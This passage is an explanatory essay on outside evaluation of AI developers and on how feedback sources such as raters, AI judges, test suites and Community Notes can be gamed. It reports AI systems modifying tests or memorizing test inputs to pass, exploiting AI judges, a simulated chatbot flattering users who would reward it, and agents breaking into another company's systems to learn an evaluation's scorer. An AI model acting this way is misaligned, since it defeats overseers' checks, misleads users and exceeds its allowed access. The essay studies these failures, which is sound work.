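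For a long time, AI companies did most of their own checking. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained that they "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Many speakers wanted legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems.

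By October 2026, developers had begun to give outsiders access, mostly on terms the developers set. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first results. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

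Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so these terms are probably less restrictive than the ones Anthropic first wanted.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025.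 Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies signed on 29 September encourages them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

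| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR itself, if it follows the plan for non-profits | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | SecureBio itself, if it follows the plan for non-profits | Anthropic | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Terms still at an early stage |
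| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not yet announced | OpenAI | Not yet announced |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Each company | Left open |

In every row, the developer chooses its evaluator, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. An evaluator that expects the developer to drop it after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, even if it funds its own work.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators who own no part of the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture doesn't fit this description well, because the audit fee may matter less to it than its other business with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

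Working inside the company should make evaluators less dependent on what its managers choose to tell them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on risks from its models. But the METR team could gradually adopt its hosts' outlook, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to soften her criticism, no matter who pays her now. Rotating evaluators would help, though replacements need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues mention the same trade-off in financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

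Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic itself invited METR.

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. One of them says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which could make it easier for them to talk.

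State law may replace some of these voluntary arrangements. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. Gujarat's old system required audits by law and had a list of certified auditors, but false reports were still widespread. The new state rules could fail in the same way if developers pick and pay their auditors and nobody repeats the auditors' work.

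In a system closer to the Gujarat experiment, a public body would randomly assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a levy on the industry. A second team would repeat a random sample of their tests. Random assignment would be difficult at first because only a handful of small groups do this work. A judgement about how dangerous a model is would also be harder to verify than a pollution reading.

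Some of an evaluator's work has a right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A public body could have a developer plant a known fault in a test model, such as a tendency to lie about failed bookings, and see whether the evaluators find it. Evaluators who missed several planted faults would probably miss real ones.

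### Influence without a lobbyist

Plants that wanted false pollution reports could hire lenient auditing firms instead of bribing an auditor for each report, and a reputation for leniency brought those firms more work. Similarly, a company that chooses between versions of a chatbot by users' ratings can favour a version that makes its users less critical, even if nobody designed it to.

Industries, however, usually influence their regulators on purpose and slowly, by organizing, funding campaigns and offering people jobs. These activities often leave records, and governments can restrict some of them. Training takes much less time and can lead a model to influence the people who check it without anyone intending that, so investigators may find no equivalent of Olney's letter. The finished model can then talk to millions of people at once.

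Carpenter and Moss's third test requires intent, so a chatbot that unintentionally made its users more lenient would fail it, even though the leniency would still weaken correction. When an AI system is the suspected influence, it makes more sense to drop the requirement of intent but still require evidence that the system caused the change.

That evidence may be easier to get for AI than for regulators. A developer can randomly choose some raters to keep away from its chatbot as a control group, while nobody can randomly shield half of a country's regulators from lobbying.

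The Gujarat reforms would also protect evaluators from the developer more than from its model. An evaluator with no financial ties to the company can still believe a convincing false answer from the model. If she uses the company's model to search thousands of test records, it also affects which problems she sees. A second evaluator who repeats some of her work can catch such mistakes, but only if he reads the original records himself or searches them with a different tool.

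## Which sources of feedback are hardest to influence

An outside evaluator who searches the original records with her own tools is hard for a developer's model to mislead, but she can't read millions of conversations. Developers therefore also rely on other judges, from users to automatic tests. Five questions help show how easily a system could influence each of them:

1. Does the system's output reach the judge? A reply can't persuade someone who never reads it.
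2. Does the system know who is judging? The simulated therapy chatbot encouraged harmful urges mainly in users whose profiles suggested they would reward it.
3. Do its effects last into later judgements? A daily user may carry them from one rating to the next, unlike a contractor who judges a single answer.
4. Does the score feed training or selection? Nothing pushes a system towards pleasing a judge whose scores nobody acts on.
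5. Who chooses and pays the judge? Gujarat's polluting plants could pick lenient auditors.

The table describes common practice, but a developer can change some of the answers. Decoupled approval, for example, stops an action from corrupting its own rating.

| Source | Output reaches the judge? | System knows the judge? | Effects last? | Feeds training or selection? | Who chooses and pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
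| User ratings | Yes | Often, through memory | Yes | Both | Users choose themselves, unpaid |
| Engagement | Yes | Often, through memory | Yes | Both | Users choose themselves, unpaid |
| Paid raters | Yes | Rarely | Little | Both | Developer |
| Experts | Yes | Rarely | Somewhat, if they test one model daily | Mostly selection | Developer |
| AI judges | Yes | In effect, if the same judge scores every answer | No, unless someone retrains the judge | Both | Developer |
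| Automatic tests and proof checkers | Yes, but persuasion has no effect | Often, if it can see the tests | No, unless it can edit them | Both | Developer |
| Physical outcomes | Only if it can affect the outcome or the instruments | Not applicable | Only if it has changed the conditions or the instruments | Sometimes both | Whoever runs the measurements |
| Delayed surveys | Yes, often for weeks beforehand | Often, through memory | Yes | Mostly selection | Developer |
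| Outside evaluators | Yes | Rarely | Somewhat, if they work with one model for long | Selection, if they can delay a release | Usually the developer |

Physical outcomes are the hardest to influence, because persuading people doesn't change whether a bridge holds. But a system that can act in the world may be able to interfere with the measuring instruments, as the apple-collecting agents did when they moved the blocks storing their feedback. Delayed surveys let people judge with hindsight, but they also give a system more time to change those people. Experts are harder to fool than users, but only in their own subject.

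### AI judges and written principles

Developers often use a second AI model to judge answers by written rules. The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic that uses one fixed list of principles for every task. The judge picks which of two answers follows a principle better, and developers train a reward model on its choices, as they do with human choices in RLHF.

Newer methods use a different list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

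Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing other warning signs and 2 for asking about medication. An answer that does only the first two scores 0.8. An answer that does all three but adds a false claim about aspirin scores 1.0, because no criterion covers the claim.

Unlike a person, an AI judge doesn't get tired, and what it reads today doesn't affect its judgement tomorrow unless someone retrains it. But a single AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and a model in training can try thousands of answers on it, whereas a trick has to work on many different people to raise human ratings reliably.

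*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges marked answers with no substance as correct up to 80 per cent of the time. Choosing an accurate judge may not solve the problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained small models that they had deliberately given some bad habits, and the models exploited the more accurate of two judges more often.

A developer may also overestimate a judge's accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels exactly on 80 per cent of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54.

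To test what happens during longer training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong AI judge providing the reward. A panel of three frontier models then reviewed the results. For each criterion the training judge had newly begun to credit, the researchers checked whether all three panel models rejected it.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
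|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rejections rose from 39% to 65% | Rejections rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The judges often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied a required claim. The strong judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but it couldn't correct for what the rubric left out. In medicine, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of prompts when using the rubric, but when the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4 per cent.

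Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9 per cent was for making true claims or leaving things out. This probably explains much of the decline, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the weights. Their panel also consisted of AI models, which may share the training judge's blind spots.

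### Several judges with the same blind spots

Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in another group, so ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between judges, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent judges, which is 2.6 in the first case and 4.8 in the second.

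The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. This is a problem for a developer that uses its own model as the judge, though people also make the same mistakes as each other.

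### Proof checkers and test suites

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules. Flattery and a confident tone don't affect the result, so unless the checker has a bug, the only way to pass is to supply a valid proof.

But someone still has to decide what the system should prove. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A useless program that always returns an empty list would have a valid proof, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

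A test suite checks less than a proof does, because it tries only particular cases. A program can pass by storing the expected answers to those cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that write and revise programs, on 30 tasks ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features.

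All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but did less well on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply memorized the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that honestly tried to build a database but couldn't get the parts to work together would also show a gap. ImpossibleBench provides clearer evidence of cheating because no program can legitimately pass its coding tasks. According to *Truthgate* (2026), frontier models often pass them anyway, for example by modifying the tests.

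Developers can reduce cheating by checking how an agent works as well as what it produces. Alibaba's Qwen Team did this, and also used an AI judge to remove badly designed tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that the share of tasks the team's model solved by cheating fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40 to 61 per cent. But stronger models may find ways of cheating that these checks miss. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

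Most of what people value can't be checked automatically. A program can verify the arithmetic in a tax return, but it can't verify that a chatbot comforted a grieving man well or was right to tell him something painful. Even in research, a program may be able to check that a proof is correct, but not that it is interesting. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model to recognize promising research using citations, which are a form of human approval and one of Neth's examples of a proxy.

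### Agreement between people who usually disagree

If no automatic check exists, a developer can look for agreement among people with different biases. The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

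Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model behind the system, which then had that name. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as:

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the user's leniency, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product of the two positions raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

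The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings, and X doesn't ask anyone about their politics. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, but it also uses other checks.

In the simplified example below, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Nine in ten raters are on the right.

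| Note | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Simple average | i_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.30 | No |
| Helpful to both sides | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Misleading but charming | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 | Yes |

A simple average would favour the partisan note. The model instead attributes the note's high ratings to the right-wing raters' viewpoint, so the note isn't published.

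The charming note is harder to catch. Suppose it deserves a rating of 0.45 from everyone, but its confident style adds 0.2 to every rating. The model can't attribute the increase to lenient raters, because the same people rate other notes normally, or to viewpoint, because both sides like the style equally. The extra 0.2 therefore goes into i_n, which rises from 0.25 to 0.45. If raters favoured all notes equally, the increase would go into μ and leave i_n unchanged, but the model can't distinguish a shared bias towards a particular kind of note from helpfulness.

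Similarly, a company that applied this method to ratings of a chatbot could discourage the chatbot from telling conservatives and liberals what each side wants to hear, but not from using a flattering style that both sides enjoy.

The risk also applies to notes written by AI. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training AI writers to raise the predicted value of i_n, but warned that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which notes become more persuasive without being accurate. AI systems now write notes on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) confirms that people still decide which ones appear.

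One field test found no sign that AI writers have already learned to win over all raters. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reported that 13 per cent of its AI writer's notes earned helpful status, compared with 18 per cent of human notes. However, the AI notes were at a disadvantage because they arrived later and so collected fewer ratings.

Another limitation is that the model places viewpoints on a single scale. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second kind of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but the standard model can't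 show that the raters who opposed them disagreed about institutions.

People can also manipulate the system. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that a bad-faith minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that small groups could also fake agreement between opposing sides, and X has since added protections.

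### Choosing the best of 20 versions

A developer that tries to protect a judge by never using its scores in training is still optimizing against it if the judge helps decide which version to release. OpenAI's HH, for example, won an A/B test used for this kind of decision.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot, and a judge's score for each is its quality plus its charm, where charm is anything that raises the score without making the chatbot better. Suppose also that quality and charm vary independently between versions, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, but this example leaves out the noise for now.

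The calculation has three steps:

1. The standard deviation of the total score is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.
2. The best of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 points above average.
3. Quality and charm contribute equally to the differences in score, so each accounts for half of the winner's lead, or about 1.3 points.

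The developer gets a better chatbot than a random choice would give, but also a considerably more charming one, and judging by the score, the improvement in quality looks twice as large as it is. Both gains grow slowly as the developer tests more versions. Each is about 0.8 points with five versions, 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with 1,000.

Selection works less well when the versions differ more in charm than in quality, as they might late in development, when all are fairly good. If charm has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the winner among 20 versions gains only 0.8 points of quality and 3.3 of charm. If the more charming versions also tend to be worse, selection can even lower quality. With a correlation of −0.6 between quality and charm, the winner would be 0.2 points worse on average than a version chosen at random.

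Companies do test many versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site. To show how much luck matters, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. More votes would reduce this kind of luck, but not the advantage a model gets from giving charming answers.

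A second judge can reveal the problem if it had no part in the choice. If it doesn't share the first judge's errors, it should score the winner about 1.3 points above average instead of 2.6. But AI judges tend to share errors, so a second one may overrate the winner for the same reasons. And if the developer keeps trying new versions until the second judge also approves, it will be selecting for whatever that judge wrongly rewards too. The same is true of an outside evaluator who can delay a release.

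### Out of reach or well informed

*The Verification Horizon* compares sources of feedback by how much they cost to use at scale, how well they reflect what people want, and how well they resist gaming. It argues that tests cost little and are fairly hard to game but cover little of what people want. AI judges cover more but are easier to game. Expert review reflects what people want and resists gaming well, but it costs too much to use at scale.

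The report describes users as "the most faithful verifiers" and fairly hard to game, because their judgements reflect how useful they found the result. This is plausible for programming, where a user will probably notice if her program crashes, but less so for advice or emotional support, where a user may never find out that a reply was bad for her.

The sources of feedback that are hardest to influence usually provide the least information about what people want. Flattery can't change a thermometer's reading, but the reading doesn't show whether anyone in the room is comfortable. A person in the room can report whether she is comfortable, though a charming host may persuade her that she is.

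A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by using each source of feedback only for what it can judge best. For the tax chatbot, a program could check the arithmetic, an accountant could check the advice, and the user could say whether she understood it. None of them would have to give an overall score that a warm tone could raise. But someone still has to decide how much each answer counts, and a developer who adjusts the weights until users are happiest will again reward the chatbot for pleasing them.

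A developer can also ask people what they want before they use the system. A new user of the tax chatbot might say that she wants to hear bad news promptly, even if it upsets her. The chatbot hasn't influenced that answer, and she knows best what she wants. But she can't foresee every situation, and her wishes may change for good reasons, so the developer will eventually have to ask her again. By then, the chatbot may have influenced what she says.
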